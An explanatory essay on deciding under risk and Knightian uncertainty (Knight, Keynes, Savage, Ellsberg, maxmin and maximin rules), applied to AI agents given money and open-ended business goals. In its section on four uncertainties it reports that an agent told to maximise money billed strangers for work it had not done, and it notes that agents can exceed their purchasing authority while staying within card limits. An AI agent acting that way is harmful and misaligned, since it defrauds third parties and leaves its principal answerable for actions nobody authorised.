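# Delegating open-ended economic decisions to AI agents when the odds are unknown

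## Risk, unmeasurable uncertainty and delegated economic decisions

Businesses and individuals now give AI agents money and broad goals such as "run this shop". An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. Goals this broad require decisions for which nobody can justify an estimate of the odds, and sometimes lead to outcomes that nobody has thought of. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1920s, mostly with human merchants and managers in mind.

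Suppose the owner of a small firm gives an agent $10,000 and tells it only to build a profitable business. The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation that hands over a decision and bears its consequences. The agent might open an online poster shop, sell translations, or leave the money in the bank.

Decision theory describes such a choice with a few terms. An *act* is something the agent could do. A *state* is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, such as strong or weak demand for posters. An *outcome* is what the act and the state produce together. To keep the arithmetic small, say that the poster shop uses up the whole $10,000, that strong demand leaves the owner $20,000 ahead, and that weak demand costs the owner the entire stake. Write p for the probability of strong demand. The *expected value* of the shop is each outcome multiplied by its probability,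 added up:

20,000p − 10,000(1 − p) = 30,000p − 10,000

If money in the bank earns nothing, the shop beats it whenever p is above one third.

Dollars may be the wrong unit, though. *Utility* is a number for how much the principal values an outcome, and expected utility averages those numbers instead of dollars. For an owner who has $15,000 in all and values every doubling of wealth equally, utility is the logarithm of wealth. The shop would leave this owner with either $35,000 or $5,000, and it beats the bank only if p exceeds ln 3 / ln 7, about 56 per cent. A large company, for which $10,000 is a small sum, could sensibly invest in the same shop at 40 per cent.

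Both calculations need a value for p before the first poster sells. Decision theorists use the word *prior* for a probability held before some piece of evidence arrives. With a prior of 0.6, the shop has an expected gain of $8,000, and with a prior of 0.1, it has an expected loss of $7,000. If the owner cannot say which prior is nearer the truth, the formula cannot help them decide.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

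The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by the way in which people arrive at them.

People can calculate some probabilities in advance. Anyone who knows that a die is fair knows that a six has one chance in six, and would learn nothing more about the odds by throwing it a few hundred thousand times. Knight thought such cases almost never arise in business, but finance has a few. The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, mentions the chance of a Victory bond being drawn. The British government repaid some of these bonds each year by lot, so a holder could work out the chance by counting bonds.

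Other probabilities come from statistics. Champagne makers cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but they lose a nearly constant share of them, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. The size of the share hardly matters. A firm with a single warehouse cannot average out its fire losses this way, so an insurer averages them across thousands of buildings.

Knight's remaining kind of probability is the bare estimate. For example, a manufacturer considering a large extension to the works calculates whatever can be measured, but the final answer is a judgment, and there are too few similar extensions to show how often such judgments are wrong. People in this position still judge how far to trust their own estimate, and they express this as a ratio, such as three chances in four. Knight considered it "fatally misleading" to treat that ratio as an objective probability.

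In the following chapter, Knight gave the two sides of this distinction the names economists still use. *Risk* is uncertainty whose probabilities people know or can estimate from many similar cases. *Unmeasurable uncertainty*, or Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty for which the evidence does not support any single probability. According to Knight, this usually happens because the situation is too close to unique for anyone to assemble a group of similar cases, and without such a group the uncertainty cannot be pooled or insured against.

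The boundary between risk and unmeasurable uncertainty is blurred, as Knight acknowledged. Nothing is wholly unique, so any case can be grouped with others if the standard of similarity is loose enough. The owner with $10,000 could look up how many new online shops survive two years, but that figure would mix hobbyists with experienced printers and include few shops that an AI agent had founded and run. Knight made the same complaint about statistics on factory extensions, saying that one could compile them but that it was hard to imagine anyone acting on them. One can also group decisions by the person who makes them, which is how employers come to trust a manager's judgment.

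Later readers disagree about what Knight meant. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, argue that his distinction between risk and uncertainty only clarified two ambiguous words, and that his substantive contribution was the threefold classification. Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research*, reviewed 238 articles from seven disciplines and found no consensus on a definition. Some theorists argue that every uncertainty can be assigned a probability.

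### Keynes on thin evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) argues that a probability is a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and that the evidence may be too thin or too mixed to determine a number.

Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would put a price on almost anything, but Keynes examined their quotations and doubted that the figures were "rationally determinate". In August 1912 they asked 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson's election as US president, 30 per cent against Taft's and 20 per cent against Roosevelt's. The three rates add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who sold equal amounts of each was sure of a profit whoever won and needed no opinion about the election. After the steamer Waratah vanished in South African waters, the reinsurance rate moved between 75 and 83 per cent as search ships left port and wreckage turned up. The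 same doubt applies when an AI agent puts a poster shop's chances of success at 62 per cent, because an exact figure can be based on very little evidence.

By 1937 Keynes had applied the point to economics. He wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or the date at which a new invention will become obsolete. Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and life expectancy was only slightly so. People must still act under such uncertainty, so they behave as though they had properly added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability.

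In the *Treatise*, Keynes also distinguishes the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the argument for it, which is the amount of relevant evidence on which the argument rests, whichever way that evidence points. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in unknown proportions, with no reason to favour either colour. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but that figure has more weight for the first.

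Business plans can differ in the same way. Suppose the agent gives two plans an even chance of success. For the first, it has the accounts of 400 comparable shops, half of them profitable. The second is a service that nobody has yet sold, and the agent has found three encouraging signs and three discouraging ones. The probability alone does not show this difference in evidence. If the agent then spends $500 on trial advertisements for the new service and few people respond, the probability of success falls but the weight of the evidence rises, because relevant evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability.

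The agent has to decide how much to spend on trials before it commits the rest of the money. Keynes recognized that more information is often worth having but at some point stops being worth the trouble, and he found no principle for determining where that point is. He was not even sure that the weight of evidence had much practical significance.

### Four uncertainties in one instruction

The $10,000 instruction involves risk in Knight's sense. Some parcels will go missing and some customers will return their posters. Carriers and retailers have long records of both, so the agent can treat these losses as a cost.

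Demand for the posters is a case of *ambiguity*, meaning that people know the possible outcomes but know their probabilities only roughly or not at all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, describes Knightian uncertainty in the same way. In his description, people know that an action might lead to bad outcomes A to E but know little or nothing about how likely each one is. In the poster shop, p might lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

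*Unawareness* is a different gap, in which some possible outcomes or actions are missing from the decision-maker's list altogether. Examples are hard to give in advance, because describing a possibility makes people aware of it, but they are easy to recognise in hindsight, as when a firm fails through an event that appeared in none of its plans, or a rival grows rich on a product that nobody had thought to offer. Knight allowed for occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. Townsend and colleagues place Knight's "true uncertainty" close to unawareness, as a question about what is possible at all, whereas Sunstein assumes the possible outcomes are listed and only their odds are unknown. An agent could add "anything else" to its list and give it a probability of 5 per cent, but it would still have no outcome to multiply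 by that probability.

The instruction also leaves the agent uncertain about what the owner wants. "Profitable" might mean profitable this year or in five years. The owner may be willing to lose the full $10,000 on a long shot, or may expect to get most of it back. The instruction also does not specify which methods are off limits. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), an agent told to make as much money as possible billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Market research will not answer these questions because the missing facts are about the owner.

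Asking the owner helps, up to a point. Knight observed that consumers rarely order goods in advance, mainly because they do not know what they will want or how badly. An owner who has never run a poster shop may be no better able to say which trade-offs would be acceptable. A spending cap does not specify those trade-offs either. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, notes that an agent can stay within a company card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy.

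People confuse these four because all of them can be described as "we don't know whether this will work". A better demand forecast narrows the ambiguity and a long talk with the owner clarifies the owner's wishes, but neither helps with the other problem. Either would add a missing possibility to the list only by luck.

### Bounded and open-ended decisions

Some delegated decisions avoid most of this. A café orders pastries every morning. Each costs $3 and sells for $5, and any left at closing time are thrown away. One more pastry is worth ordering if $5 times the chance of selling it exceeds $3, so the chance must be above 60 per cent. With two years of steady sales in the till records, an agent can see how often customers wanted at least 40 pastries, or 41, and order the right number. This decision is *bounded* because the owner has fixed the goal and the options, and the odds can be found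 in the records.

In an *open-ended decision*, the agent must also find the options, and sometimes the sub-goals, for itself. An agent told to "build a profitable business" is not told what to sell or to whom. It has to come up with options before it can compare them, and decide what counts as progress in the months before any profit could appear.

Open-ended decisions often involve unmeasurable odds, but either can occur without the other. Deciding whether to sign a twenty-year contract for copper at a fixed price involves only two options, but if Keynes was right, the odds cannot be calculated. An agent that must find a cheaper way to ship parcels has to search for its own options, but comparing them is routine once it has the carriers' quotes and delivery records.

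Companies already sell agents for both sorts of work. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents that take on continuing responsibilities, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include a bounded task, requesting a refund after a television drops in price, and an open-ended one, helping a customer start a "side hustle" and then looking for leads as it grows. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

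Other products let AI agents pay without a person approving each purchase. The financial technology company Mercury launched payment cards for agents in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). A human creates the card and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit that the agent cannot raise. The agent then fetches the card number and pays on its own. JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, blocks agents from shopping with card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). AI models take on whole businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they think up companies and run them with real money. All fifteen ventures shown there have lost money so far.

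Mercury's *Agent cards* mostly suggests fairly bounded uses, such as paying for software subscriptions and flights, but it also suggests managing online advertising. The card works just as well for an agent whose only instruction is to build a profitable business. In either case, Mercury holds the customer responsible for what the agent does with the card, just as a company is responsible for an employee's purchases.

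## Whether every uncertainty can be given a probability

The owner of the poster shop could not say whether the chance of strong demand was nearer 0.1 or 0.6. Many statisticians and economists would say that the owner still has a probability, and that offering the owner bets would reveal it. They belong to the Bayesian school, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If they are right, unmeasurable uncertainty is just risk that nobody has yet measured.

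### Betting prices and the sure loss

In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently had the idea of using the price a person puts on a bet to measure their probability. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare it to the rule by which one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if demand for the posters is strong and nothing if it is weak. The owner names a price, and a second person decides whether the owner must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If the owner thinks the ticket is worth $25 but names $10, they may have to sell it for $10, and if they name $40, they may have to buy it for $40. The only safe price is $25, so the owner's probability of strong demand is 0.25.

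Suppose the owner prices this ticket at $60, and a ticket that pays $100 on weak demand at $50. A bookmaker sells the owner both for $110. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the owner loses $10 whatever happens. If the owner's prices are $50 and $40, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the owner for $90 and collects $100. Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*, and the owner avoids it only if the two prices add up to $100. Anyone who bought equal amounts of all three Lloyd's policies on the 1912 election accepted a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that, in general, a set of prices is safe from a sure loss exactly when the prices obey the laws of probability.

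Avoiding a Dutch book makes the owner's prices consistent with each other, but they can still be badly wrong about posters. Prices of $10 and $90 are as safe from a Dutch book as prices of $60 and $40, although the shop is a bad investment judged by the first pair and a good one judged by the second.

The game also depends on strong assumptions, which Pawitan and Lee spell out. The owner must have an exact price in mind and must not care whether they buy or sell. The second person must have no separate opinion about posters, or the owner could profit by guessing it and adjusting the price. The stakes must be small compared with the owner's wealth, so that a dollar lost matters about as much as a dollar won. An owner who has $15,000 and is about to risk $10,000 of it falls far short of that last condition.

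Some recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that bets reveal beliefs. When people bet on balls drawn from an urn of partly unknown contents, many avoid the colours whose numbers they do not know. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, instead asked people to rank how strongly they disbelieved a statement, from zero for no disbelief to infinity for something impossible. Only 6.4 per cent of participants showed the same pattern in their ranks. Many people who refuse to bet on a colour may therefore not think it any less likely than the others.

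Go and Anderson also had 201 students play hide-and-seek against computer opponents. One opponent used three rooms equally often. Afterwards, between 56 and 58 per cent of the students gave the three rooms equal ranks, but only 31 to 34 per cent gave them equal probabilities. Some of this gap may be due to arithmetic, since writing the same rank three times is easier than writing one third three times.

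### Savage's axioms and small worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for small stakes in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from preferences between acts instead of prices for tickets, and set out seven axioms that he thought a reasonable person's preferences should satisfy. He then proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as though they were maximizing expected utility, with a utility for every outcome and a single probability for every event. An owner who accepts the axioms cannot say that strong demand has no probability, because their choices imply one.

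The owner could reject these axioms. The first requires preferences to be complete, which means that for any two acts, the owner must either prefer one or be indifferent between them, and cannot be undecided. An indifferent owner would choose the shop over the bank if the shop's profits rose by a dollar, but an owner who couldn't compare the two would still be undecided. According to Pawitan and Lee, Savage advised against a theory that allowed incomplete preferences. They think such preferences are unlikely to trouble statisticians. Incomplete preferences are more likely to trouble someone deciding whether to found a company.

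The best-known axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was going to win, so he should buy now. Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". But Pawitan and Lee point out that the businessman is comparing only two acts and the axiom involves four, so they explain it with a horse race instead.

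| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If horse C wins, the first two bets both pay nothing and the last two both pay $100. C therefore gives no reason to prefer one bet to the other in either pair, so the choice depends only on how A compares with B. Under the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers the bet on A to the bet on B must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C".

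Savage did not think people could apply his theory to everything. He wrote that following the proverb "look before you leap" to its extreme would mean listing every possible state of the world and then choosing one detailed plan for the rest of one's life. He thought this ridiculous, and doubted that anyone could plan even a picnic that way. He meant the theory for what he called *small worlds*, limited problems that a person can separate from the rest of life and describe in full. He could give no rule for choosing a small world and suspected that it took judgment and experience.

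In a small world, such as a horse race, all the relevant acts and states can be listed in advance. An open-ended instruction such as "build a profitable business" does not come with such a list. The agent can reduce the problem to a small world with two acts (open a shop or leave the money in the bank) and two states (strong or weak demand). Savage's axioms then apply to the reduced problem, but they cannot show whether the agent left out anything important.

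### Ellsberg's urn

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg found a very small world in which sensible people break the sure-thing principle. In the best-known example from Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball will be drawn. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow?

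These bets have the same structure as the horse-race bets, with red, black and yellow in place of A, B and C. People most often pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. For both of these bets, they know the number of winning balls.

| Bet | Winning balls | If 20 balls are black | If 40 balls are black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 20 | 40 |
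| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Someone who thinks that 20 balls are black has a good reason to bet on red, but should then choose "red or yellow", which has 70 winning balls against 60. Someone who thinks that 40 are black should choose "black or yellow", but should also have bet on black in the first choice. The same thing happens with any other guess. Write b for the probability of black. Preferring red to black means that

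1/3 > b

and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that

2/3 > 1 − b, so b > 1/3

No value of b satisfies both. Dislike of risk does not explain the choices either, since every bet pays $100 or nothing, and anyone who wants the $100 should choose the bet most likely to pay it. People who prefer the unknown odds both times contradict themselves in the same way.

Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, but that the behaviour was still "deliberate and orderly". He had tried the bets on some of the leading theorists of the day. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Others broke them and stuck to their choices even after seeing that they had done so. Savage was in this group when Ellsberg last tested him, which is awkward for the theory of rational choice that Savage himself invented.

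### How common the choices are

Economists call a preference for known odds over comparable unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected every urn experiment they could find that let them calculate the share of ambiguity-averse subjects. Eichberger and Pirner (2018), in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*, report that the published version of this review covers 39 studies, with a median share of 59 per cent. The earlier version covered 40 studies, and the share ranged from 8 to 93 per cent. Some of those subjects may have been indifferent and chosen the known odds only to break a tie. In the studies that ruled this out, the average share was 51 per cent.

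Ambiguity aversion is less common outside the classic urn experiment. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested more than 500 people with gains, losses and mixtures of the two, at high and low likelihoods, and found that aversion was not the usual response.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the other two thirds were split. None of them was perfectly consistent with expected utility, but as a group they came about as close to it as people in a matching experiment who knew all three probabilities. A model that gives the three states equal probabilities better described 45 per cent of the subjects, and one that allows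 for attitudes to ambiguity better described 43 per cent. An AI agent could not assume from these results that its principal has any particular attitude to unknown odds.

### Whether the choices are mistakes

A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that the usual preferences are a common mistake, like errors in arithmetic. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made the best version of this reply in 1961. Suppose a coin toss decides which of Ellsberg's bets you get. Under plan one, heads gives you the bet on red and tails gives you "black or yellow". Under plan two, heads gives you the bet on black and tails gives you "red or yellow". Someone with the usual preferences prefers plan one on heads and on tails, so they should prefer it overall. But whichever ball comes out of the urn, each plan wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other. Both plans therefore give exactly a one-half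 chance of $100, so there is no reason to prefer plan one.

Ellsberg disagreed, arguing that Raiffa had changed the problem and that someone facing the original bets has no coin to toss. But people can usually find a coin, which weakens his answer.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, built an experiment on similar reasoning. One box held 49 white balls and 51 red ones. A second held 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, and won $10 if a ball of that colour was drawn from its box. Before the bet took effect, a fellow student would draw two balls from the second box, showing each to everybody and putting it back before the next draw. Subjects had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result: two greens, green then yellow, yellow then green, or two yellows.

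Think about the two mixed results. Whatever the box contains, green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green. Suppose you bet on green after the first of these and on yellow after the second. If s is the share of green balls in the box, your chance of winning when the draws are mixed is

½s + ½(1 − s) = ½

The s cancels out, so you have a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the mixture of green and yellow. Betting on white after both results gives you 49 per cent. White is therefore worse for every mixture, and caution about the mixture can't justify choosing it.

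Even so, 18 of the 27 subjects chose a plan that was worse than some other plan in this way, and 17 of those 18 bet on white after both mixed results. Kuzmics and colleagues also asked how subjects would have bet without the two informative draws. Fifteen of the 17 said they would have bet on white, the ordinary Ellsberg choice, compared with only 2 of the 9 subjects whose plans fitted expected utility.

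This is a serious problem for ambiguity aversion as an explanation of Ellsberg's results. In economists' standard models of ambiguity aversion, people may worry about unknown odds, but they never choose an option that does worse than another whatever the odds turn out to be. Yet the people who avoid the unknown box when that is consistent with the models seem to be mostly the same people who avoid it when it isn't. They may just be in the habit of picking the option with stated odds. In a related experiment that Kuzmics and colleagues describe, subjects chose an urn and won if two balls drawn from it, with the first put back, had the same colour. An urn of unknown mixture can never give a lower chance of winning than a fifty-fifty urn, but 55 per cent of subjects still chose the fifty-fifty urn.

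Twenty-seven students is a small sample, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 83 per cent. The task is also harder than Ellsberg's. Kuzmics and colleagues answer that few real decisions are as simple as his, which is true, but the students may still have chosen as they did because they were confused. Nobody showed them the better plan and let them choose again, whereas Ellsberg wanted people who had seen the conflict and kept their choices. The experiment is good evidence about why most people avoid the unknown box, but weak evidence about whether Savage was wrong to side with Ellsberg on reflection.

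### Whether people suspect a rigged urn

People might avoid the unknown colours because they suspect that the experimenter filled the urn in a way that avoids paying out. Oechssler and Roomets tested this with a machine that nobody could have rigged. Students hammered nails into a board before they knew what it was for, and the experimenters then fixed the board into a box. Rubber balls dropped in at the top bounced off the nails into black or white bags, which determined how many blue and yellow marbles went into the urn. Nine of the 30 marbles were green, and each student chose once between green and one of the unknown colours.

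If the suspicion theory were right, the machine should have made people less wary, so fewer should have bet on green. Of the 121 students who saw it, 45.5 per cent bet on green, compared with 37.7 per cent of the 53 students in an ordinary version, where the experimenters said only that the numbers were unknown. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the wrong direction for the theory. Betting on green also meant accepting a lower chance of winning for anyone who thought blue and yellow equally likely. Such a person would expect 10.5 marbles of each, giving either colour a 35 per cent chance, compared with 30 per cent for green.

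Oechssler and Roomets asked for a single choice because people who make several can hedge, for instance by betting on a colour once and against it another time. *Randomize at your own Risk* discusses the same problem in experiments that pay for one decision picked at random. Such experiments may miss ambiguity aversion in people who have it, so some of the low figures in the literature could be underestimates.

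### Different prices for buying and selling

The statistician Peter Walley questioned the betting argument in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Ramsey and de Finetti required a person to name one price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. Walley allowed two prices, the most the person would pay for the bet and the least they would accept for selling it, and they do not trade at prices in between.

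An owner who thinks the chance of strong demand lies somewhere from 0.1 to 0.6 might pay up to $10 for the $100 ticket on strong demand and sell it for no less than $60. For the ticket on weak demand, the matching prices are $40 and $90. The two tickets together always pay $100, so a bookmaker loses at least $50 whether they sell the owner both (for at most $50) or buy both (for at least $150). Nobody can make a Dutch book against the owner, even though the owner has no single probability for strong demand. In general, a person is safe from a sure loss as long as at least one probability assignment fits between all their buying and selling prices. The assignments that fit form the person's *set of priors*, which are all the probability assignments they regard as admissible.

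A Bayesian can still object that this owner will miss some certain gains. Suppose somebody offers the strong-demand ticket for $45 today and the weak-demand ticket for $45 tomorrow. The owner turns down both, although together they cost $90 and are sure to pay $100. An owner who knew that both offers were coming would take them, so the problem arises only when people must decide on each offer without knowing what comes next, as most business decisions require. Missing the $10 gain is a real cost, but it is different from the sure loss that was supposed to force everyone to have exact probabilities.

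The other Bayesian objection is that the owner must eventually either open the shop or leave the money in the bank. That is true, but opening the shop shows only that the owner chose it once. It does not reveal a price at which they would have been willing to take either side of the bet. Walley's gap also does not determine which option they should choose, so the owner needs a decision rule that works with a whole set of priors. Several such rules permit Ellsberg's choices.

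### Uncertainty that nobody will insure

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty might survive even if the Bayesians are right that every uncertainty can be given a probability. The economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell proposed in 1987 that Knight had never denied that people could always form a probability. On their reading, which Langlois and Cosgel (1993) summarise in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, risk covers situations in which insurance markets work, and uncertainty covers those in which they would collapse.

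The market for insuring poster shops against weak demand might collapse. An insured owner has less reason to work hard at selling posters, which economists call moral hazard. The owners who most wanted the policy would be those with the worst posters, which is adverse selection. An insurer would refuse to sell the policy for these reasons, even if it and the owner both had exact probabilities for strong demand.

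Langlois and Cosgel think LeRoy and Singell's reading is closer to Knight than the usual textbook version, but that it misses his main concern. Moral hazard and adverse selection can arise when everyone agrees on what might happen. Buyers of used cars know less than sellers do, but both know what a bad car is. On Langlois and Cosgel's reading, Knight was worried about cases in which people cannot sort the possible outcomes into agreed classes, and somebody has to decide what the possibilities are before anyone can attach probabilities to them. This fits Knight's remarks on unprecedented decisions better, and brings his uncertainty close to unawareness. LeRoy and Singell's reading is also useful, because it separates having a probability from being able to pass the loss to somebody else. An owner whose AI agent reports a 60 per cent chance that a shop will succeed still bears the whole loss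 if it fails.

### When an AI agent supplies the number

A human owner can decline to give a probability of strong demand, but an AI agent's operator can always make it produce one. The operator can demand a figure between 0 and 1, reject any other answer, and add a few lines of code to make the figures for strong and weak demand sum to one. The agent's numbers would then pass the Dutch book test for those two tickets, even if the code had picked 0.6 at random.

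Ramsey's betting game works because the person who names a price bears any loss from betting at it. An agent that prints 0.6 loses no money of its own when demand turns out to be weak, so its figure is not a betting price in Ramsey's sense. The owner could still check whether the agent's choices match its figure, for example by seeing whether it would turn down ventures that need a 70 per cent chance of success. A match would show that the agent is consistent, but not that 0.6 was a good estimate.

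Knight insisted, against the economist Irving Fisher, that a decision involves two separate judgments, "the formation of an estimate and the estimation of its value". If the owner demands only a number from an agent, the owner gets the estimate but no judgment of how reliable it is. An agent could give a probability of 70 per cent both to selling the café's fortieth pastry and to strong demand for an untried line of posters, though only the pastry figure would be based on till records.

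How much this matters depends on the decision. The café needs only a 60 per cent chance of selling the extra pastry, so if its records support anything from 68 to 72 per cent, ordering it is right whichever figure in that range the agent uses. The poster shop needs a one-in-three chance of success to match the expected dollar return from keeping the money in the bank, and the evidence allows anything from 10 to 60 per cent. If the agent picks a single number from that range, its pick determines whether to open the shop, even though the evidence is consistent with either decision.

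## Decision rules that work without a single probability

An owner with a set of priors has a range of expected values for each option instead of a single figure. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing between options given such ranges, and these rules often lead to different choices.

Suppose the agent with $10,000 has found three options. *Hold* leaves the money in the bank. *Launch* puts all of it into the poster shop. *Pilot* is a small trial with a few designs that earns $4,000 or loses $1,000. The chance of strong demand, p, is still between 0.1 and 0.6. To keep the sums simple, this example treats utility as equal to money, which is roughly true for a large company, and ignores what the agent might learn from Pilot.

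| Option | Strong demand | Weak demand | Expected value | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | +4,000 | −1,000 | 5,000p − 1,000 | −500 | +2,000 |
| Launch | +20,000 | −10,000 | 30,000p − 10,000 | −7,000 | +8,000 |

Hold is best when p is below 0.2, Pilot is best from 0.2 to 0.36, and Launch is best above that. The owner's range for p includes all three regions, so it doesn't determine which option is best.

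Treating unknown chances as equal, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason, can lead to different choices depending on which chances are treated as equal. Sunstein considers the principle "essentially arbitrary". In the example, if strong and weak demand are equally likely, p is 0.5 and Launch beats Pilot by $5,000 to $1,500. But the owner could just as well treat every value of p between 0.1 and 0.6 as equally likely. The average is then 0.35, and Pilot beats Launch by $750 to $500.

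### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a foundation to a cautious rule. Take each act, find its lowest expected utility over the set of priors, and choose the act for which this figure is highest. If C is the set of priors and u(f) the utility of act f, the value of f is

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Each option's value is lowest at p = 0.1, where Hold is worth 0, Pilot −500 and Launch −7,000, so the owner chooses Hold. The rule also permits the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem, since the bets on red and on "black or yellow" have better worst cases than their alternatives.

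Gilboa and Schmeidler kept most of the usual requirements on preferences, including completeness, but weakened the one that rules out Ellsberg's choices. Under standard expected utility, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer a mix of f and any third act h to the same mix of g and h. For example, they must prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same in every state, because an h whose payoff varies can hedge one of the two acts and not the other.

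They then added *uncertainty aversion*: someone who is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person may prefer the coin toss to either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences meet all the conditions exactly when the person chooses as though by the formula above, for some utility and some set of priors. Only one such set fits, unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

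The theorem derives C from a person's choices, so C need not match the range that the evidence supports. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, objects that theorems of this kind redescribe behaviour without explaining it, and that formal inference alone cannot recover the beliefs behind choices. An owner who wants an agent to apply maxmin to real evidence needs another way to obtain the range.

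Maxmin can also be extremely cautious. Suppose strong demand would earn the owner $80,000 from Launch instead of $20,000. Launch is then worth $44,000 at p = 0.6, but it still has an expected loss of $1,000 at p = 0.1, so the owner holds. The value at the top of the range does not affect the choice. People do not reliably follow maxmin. In the two-box experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, only three of the 27 subjects picked a plan that maxmin recommends when every mixture of balls is admissible.

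### Worst cases in regulation

An older and simpler rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. It also leads to Hold here, but the two rules can lead to different choices. If new evidence raised the bottom of the range from 0.1 to 0.25, Pilot's lowest expected value would be $250, and the owner would choose it under maxmin expected utility. Under maximin the owner would still hold, because Pilot could still lose $1,000.

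Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, but *Maximin* (2020) lists four situations in which it is attractive. In the first, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In the second, they are highly improbable but so bad that avoiding them may still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The third involves *fat tails*, where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where maximin may make sense because nobody can run a cost-benefit test.

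For this last case Sunstein builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who defended maximin for a chooser who has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the idea with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Gardiner would apply maximin only to realistic threats.

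One objection is that such cases are trivial, since anybody would give up a small gain to avoid a possible catastrophe. Sunstein takes this seriously because real precautions usually cost a great deal. A society that faced many potential catastrophes of unknown probability could spend so much on removing one that it had nothing left for very bad hazards that were 90 per cent likely. Another common objection is that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection for pure Knightian uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to be averse to, but he accepts a version of it when people know the probability lies within a narrow range. If the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, a rule that ignores those figures discards useful knowledge.

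He therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is and what the safe option gives up. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin favours a ban, but a regulator who can easily bear a $10 million loss should allow it. Regulators do not need this comparison when a rule is worth adopting at both ends of the range of estimates, as when it costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion.

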